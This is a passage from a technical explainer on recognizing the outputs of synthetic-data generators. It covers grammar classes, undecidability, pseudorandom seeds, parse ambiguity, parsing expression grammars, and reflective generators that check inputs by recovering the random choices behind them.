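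No fan-out is large enough to express the CSV rule. If every field is the single letter x, a file with r lines of c fields contains r·c x's, but grammars of this family produce only symbol counts that follow linear formulas. A variable name that can recur any number of times causes the same problem, because a name of m letters that occurs k times contributes m·k letters.

### Context-sensitive grammars

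Context-sensitive grammars can handle all of these cases. Any condition that a program can check in memory proportional to the length of the input defines a context-sensitive language, and checking a CSV file or a list of declarations needs no more than that. The following rules generate equal numbers of a's, b's and c's:

```
S   → a S B C  |  a B C
C B → B C
a B → a b
b B → b b
b C → b c
c C → c c
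```

The string aabbcc has the derivation S, aSBC, aaBCBC, aaBBCC, aabBCC, aabbCC, aabbcC, aabbcc. The first two steps create the right number of each letter, the third puts them in order, and the rest turn capitals into terminals from left to right.

No rule shortens a string, so no string in a derivation of aabbcc can have more than six symbols. The grammar uses six symbols, which can form 6 + 6² + … + 6⁶ = 55,986 strings of at most that length. A recognizer can mark S, then repeatedly apply every rule to every marked string and mark each result that has at most six symbols. It stops when a round marks nothing new, which must happen because there are finitely many strings to mark. It accepts aabbcc if that string is marked and rejects it otherwise.

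The same argument works for any context-sensitive grammar and any input. *Membership in context-sensitive languages is computable*, from Langlib's library of theorems about formal languages, gives a version that the proof assistant Lean has checked. The proof's algorithm searches sequences of rules up to a length limit.

The search is far too slow for most purposes. With six symbols and an input of 20 tokens, there are about 4.4 quadrillion strings to consider. Peyrichou gives a time bound of 2^(O(n²)) for a method that needs only about n² memory. Marking strings is faster, at 2^(O(n)) time, but requires exponential memory.

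A much faster general method is unlikely to exist, because membership is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with memory polynomial in the input length, however long it takes. Every problem in the class reduces to a complete one, so a polynomial-time recognizer for all context-sensitive grammars would prove P = NP. Dahlhaus and Warmuth, in *Membership for Growing Context Sensitive Grammars is Polynomial*, point out that some fixed grammars are this hard. A developer therefore cannot avoid this difficulty by compiling the grammar in advance.

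Dahlhaus and Warmuth found an exception for grammars in which every rule makes the string strictly longer. Any fixed grammar of this kind has a polynomial-time recognizer. Because the string grows at every step, each symbol in a derivation has a chain of only about log n descendants leading to some symbol of the final string, where n is that string's length. Their algorithm cuts derivations into pieces along these chains, and there are only polynomially many kinds of piece.

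The polynomial can have a very high degree. The paper allows chains of up to about 6·log n labels, where the base of the logarithm is the smallest ratio by which any rule lengthens its symbols. With ten possible labels and a ratio of 1.5, a crude count gives around n³⁴ label sequences. The class also leaves out some simple languages. It includes the language of strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, but not the language of strings made up of a text, its reversal and the text again, because a short chain can carry only about log n bits of information from one part of the string to another.

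### Unrestricted grammars

The argument for decidability fails once rules can shorten the string. A derivation of a six-symbol string might pass through a string of a billion symbols, and no formula based on the input length limits how far the recognizer must search.

Unrestricted grammars define the recursively enumerable languages, those whose members some program can list. In *Closure Properties of Unrestricted Grammars*, Dvorak and Blanchette (2023) used these grammars instead of Turing machines to give a Lean-checked proof that the union of two recursively enumerable languages is also recursively enumerable. A recognizer can search derivations in order of length and accept when it finds one that produces the input. If the input is outside the language, the search may go on forever.

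One such language is the set of programs that eventually halt. The University of Texas at Austin lecture notes *Undecidability* give the standard proof that no recognizer for it always finishes. Suppose a program HALTS(p, x) always correctly determined whether program p halts on input x. We could then write a program TROUBLE(x) that loops forever if HALTS(x, x) returns yes and halts if it returns no. If TROUBLE halts when given its own text, then HALTS returned yes, so TROUBLE loops. If it loops, then HALTS returned no, so TROUBLE halts. Both cases are contradictions, so HALTS cannot exist.

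Running a second search in parallel for proof that the input is outside the language would not help in general, because no program can list exactly the programs that run forever. Langlib's *Closure properties of recursively enumerable languages* includes a Lean-checked proof of this result. A gate could reject any input whose derivation it has not found within a time limit. It would then make no false accepts, but it would wrongly reject every string whose derivation takes longer to find.

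### Generators written as programs

Most developers write their generator in an ordinary programming language, not as a grammar. Such a generator can have an undecidable support even if it is only a few lines long:

```
repeat
    k ← a random program, with any input written into its text
    t ← a random whole number
    run k for t steps
until k has halted
print k
```

Each pass through the loop is finite because it runs k for only t steps. The loop ends with probability one because some programs halt immediately and the generator will eventually pick one. So a developer could train a model on the generator's output.

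Suppose program k halts after s steps. The generator has some chance of drawing k together with a number t of at least s, so k is in the support. If k never halts, the generator never prints it, whatever t it draws. The support is therefore exactly the set of halting programs, so an exact gate would have to decide the halting problem. Loyola Marymount University's *Computability Theory* uses much the same procedure, without the random choices, to list all halting programs.

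The developer in this example has the complete source code, so the obstacle remains even when the rules are fully known. It also follows that no tool can take an arbitrary generator's code and produce an exact recognizer for its output, which is why tools that run a generator backward have to restrict what the generator may do.

The difficulty comes from t, which has no upper limit and is not recorded in the output. If the generator printed t beside k, a recognizer could run k for t steps and check whether it halted. If t could never exceed a million, the recognizer could run k for up to a million steps and accept if it halted. When a developer can choose what the generator prints, printing a hidden choice such as t may make an otherwise impossible check simple.

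Capping the generated programs at L characters makes the generator's support finite, so some lookup table is an exact gate. But no method can compute this table for every L, because such a method would solve the halting problem.

Recognition is decidable if the generator is guaranteed to terminate, meaning that every random choice has finitely many options and every possible sequence of choices ends. The tree of all possible runs is then finite, so a program can list every output and check whether a given string is among them. The halting generator breaks this condition because t has infinitely many possible values. Drawing t with coin flips, by adding one until the coin lands tails, gives each choice only two options, but the sequence of all heads never ends.

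The size bound can vary with the input, so the support can still be infinite. Suppose a generator first draws a length n, then makes a finite number of choices and always prints a string of length n. To test an input, the recognizer measures its length and runs the generator with that n on every possible sequence of choices. It accepts if any run prints the input.

The time to enumerate all runs doubles with each yes-or-no choice. At a million runs per second, 20 choices take about a second, 40 take 13 days and 60 take over 36,000 years. If the generator prints from left to right, the recognizer can save time by abandoning a run as soon as the output differs from the input. If the support is small, the developer can enumerate it once and store the results, as with the 7 million arithmetic expressions of Voigt and colleagues.

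### Supports that hide a random seed

Some generators satisfy both conditions and still have no usable recognizer. A cryptographic pseudorandom generator expands a short random seed into a longer string that looks random. One that expands 128 bits to 256 has 2¹²⁸ seeds, so it can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit strings. A recognizer could try every seed, but at a trillion seeds per second this would take about 10¹⁹ years.

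Any efficient exact recognizer would break the pseudorandom generator. If the generator is secure, every efficient program accepts its outputs and truly random strings at almost the same rate. An exact recognizer, however, accepts every output of the generator and accepts a truly random 256-bit string with probability at most 2¹²⁸/2²⁵⁶, or 2⁻¹²⁸.

Allowing the gate some errors does not help. A gate that wrongly rejected 10% of the generator's outputs and wrongly accepted 10% of random strings would still easily be enough to tell the two apart.

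The argument assumes that secure pseudorandom generators exist, which nobody has proved. The fast algorithms for logical formulas that OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2026 refuted related hardness assumptions, but not this one. The complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo said in AFP's *L'hypothèse de leur vie renversée par une IA ?* that the result does not threaten computer security, although work building on it might require stronger encryption.

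This matters for synthetic data that contains session tokens, digital signatures or hashes. If a record includes both a message and its checksum, the gate can recompute the checksum. But if the generator computed a 64-digit hexadecimal token from a secret seed that it did not print, the gate can check only the token's length and characters, so it will accept tokens that the generator could never have produced. These false accepts are unlikely to affect a model's answer, because a secure token looks random to any efficient program.

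Nearly all generators use a seed in another way, as the source of their random choices. Suppose a generator makes 100 choices with three options each, and each combination gives a different string. The developer intends a support of 3¹⁰⁰ strings, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. If the program starts from a 32-bit seed and prints one string per seed, it can reach at most 4.3 billion of them. Developers often fix a single seed for reproducibility, and then the program can print only the strings in the training set.

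A gate that accepted only the reachable strings would reject almost everything the developer meant to include. The sensible convention is to define the support as if every random choice were truly random and independent. The model cannot practically learn the difference, because its training sample looks like one drawn from the intended support.

### A parser followed by coded checks

The practical design for most generators is a context-free parser followed by ordinary code that examines the parse tree. The parser handles nesting and punctuation, and the code checks conditions that connect distant parts of the input, such as scoping, types, uniqueness and matching lengths. This avoids the running time of a general context-sensitive recognizer, because each check is written for one condition. Checking that the second half of a string of length n copies the first takes n/2 comparisons, whereas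 the general method for tree-adjoining grammars takes on the order of n⁶ steps.

Software testers also describe valid inputs with a context-free grammar plus logical constraints. ISLa generates test inputs from such a description. Its *Electronic Appendix to "Input Invariants"* (2022) covers definition before use, redefinition and length constraints. ISLa also lets users write Python code for conditions that are too complex for its constraint language. *FLAT* (2025) treats a grammar with constraints as a data type for a function's string inputs.

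These tools have to find inputs that satisfy the constraints, which is much harder than checking an input that already exists. When *Fuzzing MLIR Compilers with Custom Mutation Synthesis* (2024) applied ISLa to programs for a compiler framework, with constraints on definition before use and on redefinition, the solver often stalled on requests for more than ten inputs and produced no valid programs. Crump and colleagues found that FANDANGO, a faster tool, took over ten seconds to generate one CSV file with three rows and three columns. A gate can check such a file by counting the separators on each line. They also note that a parser can ignore these conditions because a program can check them afterward.

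As a worked example, take a generator of short programs that declare variables and print one of them. In this grammar, V is a name and N is a number:

```
P → let V = E ; P  |  print V
E → E + T  |  T
T → V  |  N
```

The generator keeps a list of the names it has declared. It uses only names from the list in expressions and gives each new variable a name that is not on the list. The gate's check walks through the parse tree from left to right with a set of declared names, which starts empty. At each declaration it does three things:

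1. It looks up every name in the expression and rejects the program if one is missing from the set.
2. It rejects the program if the new variable's name is already in the set.
3. It adds the new name to the set.

At the print statement, the check looks up one more name. Here is what happens to five inputs:

| Input | Parser | Coded check |
|---|---|---|
| let x = 3 ; let y = x + x ; print y | Accepts | Accepts |
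| let x = 3 ; let y = x + z ; print y | Accepts | Rejects: z has no declaration |
| let x = 3 ; let x = 4 ; print x | Accepts | Rejects: x has two declarations |
| let x = x + 1 ; print x | Accepts | Rejects: x occurs in its own declaration |
| let x = ; print x | Rejects | Does not run |

The code must check the expression before adding the new name. Otherwise, it would accept the fourth program, which the generator cannot produce. If the set is stored as a hash table, the check takes time roughly proportional to the length of the program. To handle nested blocks, the code would keep a stack of sets, one for each open block. To check types, it would store a type with each name.

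The check must also cover conventions that the developer may not think of as rules. If the generator always names its variables x1, x2, x3 and so on in order of declaration, a program that declares x2 first is outside the generator's support even though its scoping is correct.

### Reusing a rejection filter

Many generators enforce conditions by drawing a candidate, testing it and starting again if it fails. The support is then the set of candidates that pass the test. If the developer already has an exact recognizer for the candidates, running the generator's own test function after it makes an exact gate.

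Reusing the test works only if it always finishes, depends only on the printed input, and gives the same answer each time. The filter of Voigt and colleagues can give different answers for the same expression because it tests expressions on random numbers. An expression that is valid on 0.1% of the interval yields on average about 1,000 valid pairs in a million attempts, exactly the number required, so it passes roughly half the time. A gate that ran the filter again would reject about half of such expressions, including some from the training data.

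The strict definition of support is awkward here too. It includes an expression valid on 0.05% of the interval, because the expression has a nonzero chance of passing, though it would never pass in practice. Testing every expression on the same fixed list of numbers solves both problems, because the generator and the gate then always accept the same expressions.

Time limits cause similar trouble. If a generator discards candidates whose test takes more than ten seconds, a gate on a faster computer will accept some inputs that the generator would have discarded. Counting steps instead of seconds removes the dependence on the machine. Developers also often filter out examples they have set aside for testing the model. The gate should omit this filter, or it would refuse the inputs on which the developer measured the model's accuracy.

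### A costly check: puzzles with one solution

A filter can be exact and reusable but require a lot of computation. A sudoku generator, for example, fills a 9 × 9 grid correctly, erases some digits at random and keeps the puzzle only if it has exactly one solution. Written as text, a puzzle is 81 characters, each a digit or a dot. A finite automaton can check this format in 81 steps.

Checking for a unique solution requires a search. The gate picks an empty cell, tries each digit that the row, column and box allow, and continues to the next cell. When it reaches a contradiction, it goes back and tries another digit. It rejects the puzzle if it finds a second solution or finishes the search without finding one. The generator's task is slightly easier because it starts from a filled grid, which is already one solution, but it still has to rule out a second.

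On a 9 × 9 grid, a good solver usually takes milliseconds. The gate can also reject any puzzle with fewer than 17 digits without a search, because no such puzzle has a unique solution. For grids of arbitrary size, deciding whether a puzzle with one known solution has another is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponential time on some inputs. A user could submit such an input on purpose to tie up the gate. A limit on search steps would prevent this, but the gate would then reject some valid puzzles.

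The amount of computation also depends on when the generator stops erasing digits. If it continues until removing any other digit would allow a second solution, the support contains only puzzles in which every digit is necessary. The gate then has to remove each digit in turn and confirm that a second solution appears, which takes 25 more searches for a puzzle with 25 digits.

A developer who expects to need a gate can design the generator so that the check runs quickly. The generator could keep only puzzles that can be solved completely with a fixed list of deduction rules, such as filling in a cell when only one digit fits. The rules write a digit only when the puzzle forces it, so any puzzle they solve has exactly one solution. The gate runs the same rules and accepts if they fill the grid. This takes time polynomial in the grid size, because each deduction fills a cell or rules out a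 digit. The generator's support is smaller because it excludes puzzles that require trial and error, so the model never sees those in training.

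## Theory of ambiguity and its effect on a gate

A grammar is ambiguous if it gives at least one string more than one parse tree. The arithmetic rules are ambiguous because they put brackets around the argument of a function but not around a sum or difference. The string x − x − x therefore has two parse trees, one for (x − x) − x, which equals −x, and one for x − (x − x), which equals x.

Two derivations of a string can differ only in the order of their steps and still give the same tree. The textbook *Tree Automata* (2015) therefore defines ambiguity by leftmost derivations, which always rewrite the leftmost nonterminal. The string x − x − x has two of these, the first for x − (x − x) and the second for (x − x) − x:

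```
E ⇒ E − E ⇒ x − E ⇒ x − E − E ⇒ x − x − E ⇒ x − x − x
E ⇒ E − E ⇒ E − E − E ⇒ x − E − E ⇒ x − x − E ⇒ x − x − x
```

### Counting and storing the trees

Let C(n) be the number of trees for a string of x's joined by n binary operators. As in the count of all arithmetic trees, the operator at the top divides the others between its two sides, so C(0) = 1 and

C(n) = Σ C(k) · C(n − 1 − k), with k running from 0 to n − 1.

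The tree counts are the Catalan numbers. Expressions with one to six operators have 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and 132 trees respectively, and an expression with twenty has about 6.6 billion. Peyrichou gives the approximation 4ⁿ/(n^1.5·√π) for n operators, so each further operator multiplies the count by nearly four.

The trees share most of their parts, and a shared parse forest stores each part once. It has one node for each pairing of a nonterminal with a substring it can produce, and the node lists every way to split that substring. For 21 x's joined by twenty minus signs, the forest needs 231 expression nodes and 1,540 splits in total. A program can count the trees without listing them by multiplying the counts for the two sides at each split and adding the results at each node. A CYK table becomes a forest if the parser records every split that works. Peyrichou credits Billot and Lang (1989) with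 showing that on the order of n³ space is enough.

### When a second tree matters

Ambiguity does not affect whether a recognizer accepts a string, because one parse tree is enough. A gate can therefore be exact even for a highly ambiguous grammar, though Earley's algorithm may run more slowly.

Ambiguity becomes a problem when another part of the system uses the parse tree. *Logic for Unambiguous Context-Free Languages* (2016) mentions this problem for compilers, where a program with two derivations can give different results for the same input.

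Training labels have the same problem. Suppose a generator builds a random tree, computes the label from that tree and prints the expression without extra brackets. The model has to name the function. If every choice in the generator has equal chances, the two trees of x − x − x are equally likely, because they use the same rules equally often. About half of the training examples with this string then have the label x and half have −x, so no model can be right more than half the time. With six minus signs, the 132 trees compute six different functions:

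| Function | −5x | −3x | −x | x | 3x | 5x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees that compute it | 1 | 15 | 50 | 50 | 15 | 1 |

The best possible answers, x and −x, each match 38% of the labels. An LR parser that groups from the left always gets −5x, which matches one label in 132. If the deployed system checked the model's answers by evaluating the parser's tree, it would report an error for almost every answer.

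Labels can conflict with the gate's parses even if the generator's and the gate's grammars are both unambiguous. A generator with the rules E → x − E | x always groups to the right, so it labels x − x − x as x. A gate with the rules E → E − x | x accepts the same strings but groups to the left, so its tree for x − x − x evaluates to −x.

Voigt and colleagues avoid the problem by running the generated program itself to get its outputs and by writing operators before their operands, so the two trees become − − x x x and − x − x x. They use "semantic ambiguity" for the reverse situation, in which several programs compute the same function.

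Ambiguity can also cause errors in a check that runs after the parser. Suppose a generator discards expressions that are undefined everywhere, and it can build the string x / x − x from two trees. The tree for x / (x − x) divides by zero for every x, so the generator discards it. The tree for (x / x) − x equals 1 − x wherever x is not zero, so the generator keeps it, and the string is in the support. A gate whose parser groups to the right would test only the first tree and wrongly reject the string. If instead the generator always grouped to the right and the gate's parser to the left, the gate would wrongly accept it.

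In *Resolvable Ambiguity*, Palmkvist, Castegren and colleagues (2019) describe an example from OCaml. A programmer nests one list of cases inside another, then adds a final case meant for the outer list. The compiler attaches it to the inner list, where the values are strings, not numbers, and reports a type error. If a generator built the intended tree and printed it without brackets, a gate made from OCaml's parser and type checker would reject the output.

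If the generator can build every tree the grammar allows, an exact gate must accept a string when any of its trees passes the check. If the string has at most six operators, the gate can try every tree. For longer strings, some checks can run directly on the parse forest. For example, a type checker can store the set of types that each node's splits allow at that node.

### Why no algorithm detects every ambiguity

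Researchers have known since the early 1960s that no algorithm can decide for every context-free grammar whether it is ambiguous. The proof uses the Post correspondence problem, which is to decide, given a list of pairs of strings, whether some sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, spells the same text on both sides. The lecture slides *Undecidable Problems* give an example with the pairs (1, 111), (10111, 10) and (10, 0). Taking the second pair, the first twice and then the third spells 101111110 on both sides. No algorithm solves this problem for every list, because the pairs can encode the steps of a running program so that a solution exists exactly when the program halts.

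Any list of pairs can be turned into a grammar. For this one, let p, q and r be markers for the first, second and third pairs:

```
S → U  |  V
U → 1 U p    |  10111 U q  |  10 U r  |  1 p    |  10111 q  |  10 r
V → 111 V p  |  10 V q     |  0 V r   |  111 p  |  10 q     |  0 r
```

U produces the left-hand strings of the chosen pairs and V produces the right-hand strings. Both end with markers that list the chosen pairs in reverse order. These markers determine which rules U or V used, so neither can produce the same string in two ways. The grammar is therefore ambiguous only if U and V produce a common string, which happens exactly when the list of pairs has a solution. In this example, both produce 101111110rppq. An algorithm that correctly decided whether any grammar is ambiguous would solve the Post correspondence problem, and therefore the halting problem.

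### Languages with no unambiguous grammar

Rewriting a grammar's rules can often remove ambiguity, as it did in the version of the arithmetic grammar for LR parsing. But some context-free languages are inherently ambiguous, meaning that every context-free grammar for them is ambiguous. *Tree Automata* gives the example of the language whose strings are a's, then b's, then c's, with as many a's as b's or as many b's as c's.

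A natural grammar for this language has one set of rules that matches a's with b's and another that matches b's with c's. Both sets produce aabbcc. Showing that no other grammar avoids such overlaps takes a proof, and Makarov (2019) gives an algebraic one in *Bounded languages described by GF(2)-grammars*. He uses grammars that accept a string only if it has an odd number of parse trees. An unambiguous grammar gives each string at most one tree, so it defines the same language under this rule as under the usual one. A language that no grammar defines under the odd-number rule therefore has no unambiguous grammar. Makarov used this method to settle a long-open case, the language in which the number of a's differs from the number of b's or the number of b's differs from the number of c's.

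A gate for the example language only has to count letters. But if the training label records which pair of counts the generator was set to match, the label can't be recovered from aabbcc alone, so the generator would have to output that choice.

Regular languages, including all finite ones, are never inherently ambiguous, but removing the ambiguity from a grammar can make it enormous. *A Lower Bound on Unambiguous Context Free Grammars via Communication Complexity* (2024) studies strings of 2n letters, each a or b, with two a's exactly n places apart. An ambiguous grammar for this language has size on the order of log n, while an unambiguous one is doubly exponentially larger. With n = 3, the string aaaaaa contains three such pairs and so has several trees. A short program can check membership with n comparisons, so a developer who needs only a yes or no has no reason to make the grammar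 unambiguous.

### Finding ambiguity and designing it out

Partial tests still help. If a parser generator builds an LR table without conflicts, the grammar is unambiguous. A conflict doesn't prove that the grammar is ambiguous, since the usual grammar for even-length palindromes is unambiguous but still causes one. *Walking on SR-automata to detect grammar ambiguity* (2019) describes a method that examines one conflict at a time. It uses an approximation of the parser to find candidate strings that the parser might accept through either branch, then checks them on the exact parser.

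A conservative approximation replaces the strings each rule can produce with a larger but simpler set, usually a regular language, for which a program can decide whether two alternatives overlap or a string can be split in two ways. If neither occurs in the larger sets, the grammar is unambiguous. If either does, the grammar may still be unambiguous. For example, an approximation that ignores how brackets match could split sin(x + x) at the plus sign and report an ambiguity that does not exist.

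A third method counts the parse trees of every string up to some length. For the arithmetic rules, it finds an ambiguity at five tokens. If the search finds nothing, longer strings may still be ambiguous. *Undecidable Problems* gives a list of four pairs whose shortest solution uses 66 pairs. The corresponding grammar has only 18 rules, but its shortest ambiguous string has at least 198 tokens. But if the generator has a length limit, a search up to that limit shows whether any string the gate could accept is ambiguous.

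Palmkvist and colleagues point out that unambiguous grammars can become ambiguous when combined. For example, the left-grouping and right-grouping subtraction rules are each unambiguous, but a grammar that allows both gives x − x two trees. A developer who combines two generators should therefore test for ambiguity again.

Palmkvist and colleagues propose detecting ambiguity when the user enters a string and asking the user to add brackets. They call a tree resolvable if some string has that tree and no other. For languages with balanced brackets, their algorithm decides which trees of a given input are resolvable and returns a shortest unambiguous string for each of them. This would not help with the original arithmetic rules, which have no grouping brackets. Neither tree of x − x − x is resolvable under those rules, because x − x − x is the only string for both trees.

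The generator can remove the ambiguity by printing every bracket:

```
E → ( E op E )  |  f(E)  |  x
```

With brackets around every binary operation, the two trees print as ((x − x) − x) and (x − (x − x)), and an LR parser recovers the generator's tree. An expression with six binary operators grows from 13 tokens to 25. Writing operators first also makes the tree recoverable, without adding tokens. Both changes alter the support, so an exact gate would reject x − x − x. If users are to type it without brackets, a program has to add them according to a stated convention before the input reaches the gate.

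### Parsing expression grammars

A parsing expression grammar, or PEG, avoids ambiguity by fixing the order in which the parser tries alternatives. In A ← e₁ / e₂, the parser tries e₂ only if e₁ fails at the current position. If e₁ succeeds, the parser never returns to e₂, even if a later part of the rule fails. Each input therefore has at most one parse tree. The parser runs in linear time because it stores intermediate results. Python's main implementation has used a PEG parser since version 3.9.

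The notation looks like that of a context-free grammar, so developers may be tempted to copy the rules across. Take these two versions:

```
Context-free:  S → A c     A → a  |  a b
PEG:           S ← A c     A ← a  /  a b
```

The context-free rules produce `ac` and `abc`. On `abc`, the PEG parser matches `A` with `a`, looks for `c` and finds `b`. Because the first alternative succeeded, the parser does not go back to try `a b`, and it rejects `abc`. Putting `a b` first fixes this grammar.

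Reordering the alternatives does not always work. The earlier rules S → a S a | ε generate every even number of a's, but a PEG that tries a S a first accepts only lengths 0, 2, 6, 14, 30 and so on, where each number is two more than twice the previous one. On four a's, the innermost calls consume letters that the outer calls need, so the parser stops after two. Trying ε first is worse. It always succeeds, so the parser accepts only the empty string. The developer has to write different rules, such as S ← a a S / ε.

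Copied rules of this kind cause false rejects but no false accepts, if the parser must consume the whole input. Kim and Park (2026), in *Separating Parsing Expression Grammars using Cell-Probe Lower Bounds*, note that the original definition of PEGs does not require this. Under that definition, the rule S ← ε accepts every string, because matching nothing counts as success. A gate therefore needs an explicit test for the end of the input. The parser must also terminate. A basic PEG parser would not terminate on a copy of the arithmetic rules, because to match E op E it first calls E again at the same position, and repeats this endlessly.

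PEGs can define every deterministic context-free language, so there is a PEG for the bracketed arithmetic generator. They can also define some languages that are not context-free, such as the strings made of equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, in that order. Kim and Park proved that PEGs cannot define every context-free language. Their counterexample is a linear language, meaning that it has a grammar with at most one nonterminal on the right of each rule.

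The proof uses strings that contain a list of records, then a vector of bits, then a query key. Each record has a key and some bits, both written backward. A string is valid if some record's key matches the query key and that record's bits share an odd number of 1s with the vector. A PEG can recognize the valid strings by trying the records in turn, but no PEG can recognize the set of those strings written in reverse.

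An earlier theorem shows that a PEG for the reversed strings would give an automaton for the original ones. It adds one memory node for each symbol it reads, with a fixed number of pointers to existing nodes, and can inspect only a few nodes near the newest one. With n² records of n bits each, the query key needs only on the order of log n symbols, so the automaton could answer a query with on the order of log n memory accesses. Young Kun Ko had proved that this problem needs roughly (log n)² accesses, ignoring smaller factors, so neither the automaton nor the PEG can exist. Kim and Park checked their argument in Lean, with Ko's bound as an assumption.

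No tool can therefore translate every context-free generator into an exact PEG gate, but CYK and Earley handle all of them. Kim and Park also proved that appending a regular language to a language that has a PEG can produce a language that has none. This means a developer cannot always build a gate by writing a PEG for each part of the input and running them in sequence. In their construction, a new symbol between the two parts solves the problem because it marks where the first part ends. If the generator prints such a separator, the combined gate is easy to write.

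## Software that derives the recognizer from the generator

A developer who writes a gate by hand has two programs, the generator and the gate, that describe the same set of inputs. Every change to the generator needs a matching change to the gate, and forgetting one causes false accepts or false rejects. Software testers have the same problem, and some have built tools that use a single definition both to generate inputs and to recognize them.

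These tools come from property-based testing. *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (Ng, Mittelman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as checking that a property holds over a whole class of inputs, whereas an ordinary unit test checks one input. Koen Claessen and John Hughes published the best-known library for it, QuickCheck, in 2000. The programmer writes the property as a short program, and the library runs it on many random inputs.

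A standard example uses binary search trees. Each tree is either an empty leaf or a node with a number and two subtrees. All numbers in the left subtree are smaller than the node's number, and all numbers in the right subtree are larger. One property to test is that inserting a number into a valid search tree gives another valid search tree.

Most random trees are out of order, so testers write a generator that builds only valid ones. They also write a predicate, a yes-or-no test of validity, to check that the tree is still valid after the insertion. The predicate is a recognizer for the generator's support. Writing the two separately is hard when the validity condition is complicated. *Beginner's Luck* (2016), which proposes a language for such generators, notes that researchers have published whole papers on generating well-typed programs.

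### Free generators

Testers have a saying that "a generator is a parser of randomness". A generator turns a series of random choices into a data structure, much as a parser turns a series of characters into one. Goldstein and Pierce (2022) made this idea precise in *Parsing Randomness*.

They start with a generator for trees that hold true or false at each node. It flips a coin to choose between a leaf and a node. For a node, it flips again to choose the value, then builds the two subtrees the same way, up to a maximum height. Replacing each coin flip with an instruction to read a letter gives a parser, where `l` means leaf, `n` node, `t` true and `f` false. The parser turns `ntll` into a node with the value true and two leaves, and `ntlnfll` into the same node with a false node in place of its right leaf.

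A free generator is a data structure that a program can interpret in either of these ways. It has five kinds of building block:

| Block | Read as a generator | Read as a parser of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | Returns a fixed value | Returns the value and reads nothing |
| Select | Picks one of several labelled options at random | Reads a letter and takes the option with that label, or fails |
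| Pair | Runs two parts in turn and returns both results | Does the same |
| Map | Applies a function to a result | Does the same |
| Void | Produces nothing | Always fails |

The same structure also defines a probability distribution over choice sequences. Goldstein and Pierce proved that drawing a sequence from this distribution and parsing it gives each value with the same probability as running the generator. The published version, *Parsing randomness*, extends the theorem to monadic generators, in which later steps can depend on earlier values. Enforcing the arithmetic generator's six-operator cap requires this extension if the number of operators allowed in the right operand depends on how many the left one used.

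The parser in this theorem reads the generator's choices, but a gate receives finished inputs. For some generators, the two are the same. If the arithmetic generator writes operators first and each option is labeled with the token it prints, the choices for x × sin(x + x) are ×, x, sin, +, x, x, which is also the printed string. The parser is then an exact recognizer, and the developer doesn't need to write any more code.

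Goldstein and Pierce also define the derivative of a free generator, which is the generator that remains after a given choice. A gate could take one derivative for each token it reads. After it reads × and x, the remaining generator produces one more expression. The gate rejects the input as soon as only Void remains, and accepts it if the gate has a finished value when the input ends.

Most generators do not print their choices so directly. In ordinary notation, the same six choices produce a string with brackets and with the symbols in a different order. The search tree generator returns a tree, with no record of the choices that produced it. A gate for these generators has to recover the choices from the output.

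### Reflective generators

*Reflecting on Random Generation* (Goldstein, Frohlich and colleagues, 2023) introduced reflective generators, which take a finished value and compute the random choices that could have produced it. The main motivation was shrinking, which reduces an input that triggers a bug to a smaller one that still triggers it. The Python library Hypothesis shrinks the generator's choices and runs the generator again, so it needs a record of the original choices.

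*The Monadic Profunctor Paradigm of Bidirectional Programming*, by Xia, Frohlich and colleagues, illustrates the problem with the example of a configuration file that a user submits because it breaks an analysis tool. The file did not come from the generator, so there is no record of the generator's choices, but a reflective generator can reconstruct suitable ones. A gate also receives inputs without such a record. *Reflecting on Random Generation* lists checking validity among the method's other uses.

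Here is the search tree generator from Xia and colleagues' slides in simplified notation, with the programmer's annotations on the right:

```
bst(lo, hi):
    if lo > hi:
        return Leaf                        exact Leaf
    otherwise pick one:
        leaf (weight 1):
            return Leaf                    exact Leaf
        node (weight 5):
            x ← a number from lo to hi     focus on the node's number
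            l ← bst(lo, x − 1)             focus on the left subtree
            r ← bst(x + 1, hi)             focus on the right subtree
            return Node l x r
```

Running the generator forward ignores the annotations. If bst(1, 10) picks node, 4, leaf and leaf, it returns a tree with 4 at the top and two leaves.

Running it backward gives each step a value, and the step returns the set of choice sequences that could have produced it:

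- `exact Leaf` returns the empty sequence if the value is a leaf. Otherwise it returns the empty set, meaning that no sequence works.
- `focus` extracts one part of the value and passes it to the step. If the value has no such part, the result is the empty set.
- The number step returns the number if it lies between lo and hi, and the empty set otherwise.
- The pick step tries every option, puts the option's label in front of each sequence it gets back, and collects the results.
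- Consecutive steps join each sequence from one step to each sequence from the next, so a single empty set makes the whole result empty.

The following table shows the result of running bst(1, 10) backward on two trees. One has 4 at the top and two leaves, and the other has 5 at the top with 6 on its left.

| Step | 4 with two leaves | 5 with 6 on its left |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf option | Not a leaf: empty | Not a leaf: empty |
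| Number at the top | 4 is in 1–10: {4} | 5 is in 1–10: {5} |
| Left subtree | bst(1, 3) can give a leaf: {leaf} | 6 is not in 1–4: empty |
| Right subtree | bst(5, 10) can give a leaf: {leaf} | bst(6, 10) can give a leaf: {leaf} |
| Combined result | {node 4 leaf leaf} | empty |
| Gate | Accepts | Rejects |

The gate rejects the second tree because no choices lead to it. The limit of 4 comes from the generator's expression x − 1, so the developer doesn't have to write the ordering rule a second time. If the developer changes x − 1 to x − 2, the gate changes with it.

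The recovered choices also give the input's density. The tree with 4 at the top has probability 5/6 × 1/10 × 1/6 × 1/6, or 1 in 432. If several choice sequences lead to the same value, the gate can add their probabilities. A developer could use this probability to flag inputs that the generator can produce but the model almost never saw in training.

The programmer has to add five annotations, of two kinds. Both kinds are shorthand for two basic operations: `lmap`, which applies a function to the value as it passes backward, and `prune`, which allows that function to fail.

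### When the two directions agree

The annotations can still be wrong. If the programmer swaps the annotations for the left and right subtrees, the training data stays correct because the forward run does not use them, but the gate compares the right subtree with the range for the left one. It then rejects a valid tree with 4 at the top and 7 on the right, since 7 is not between 1 and 3, and accepts an invalid tree with 7 on the left.

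Li-yao Xia, Dominic Orchard and Meng Wang studied such errors in *Composing bidirectional programs monadically (with appendices)* (2019). They introduced bigenerators, which serve as both generators and predicates and are a forerunner of reflective generators. A bigenerator is complete if its generator can produce every value that its predicate accepts, so a gate built from a complete bigenerator makes no false accepts.

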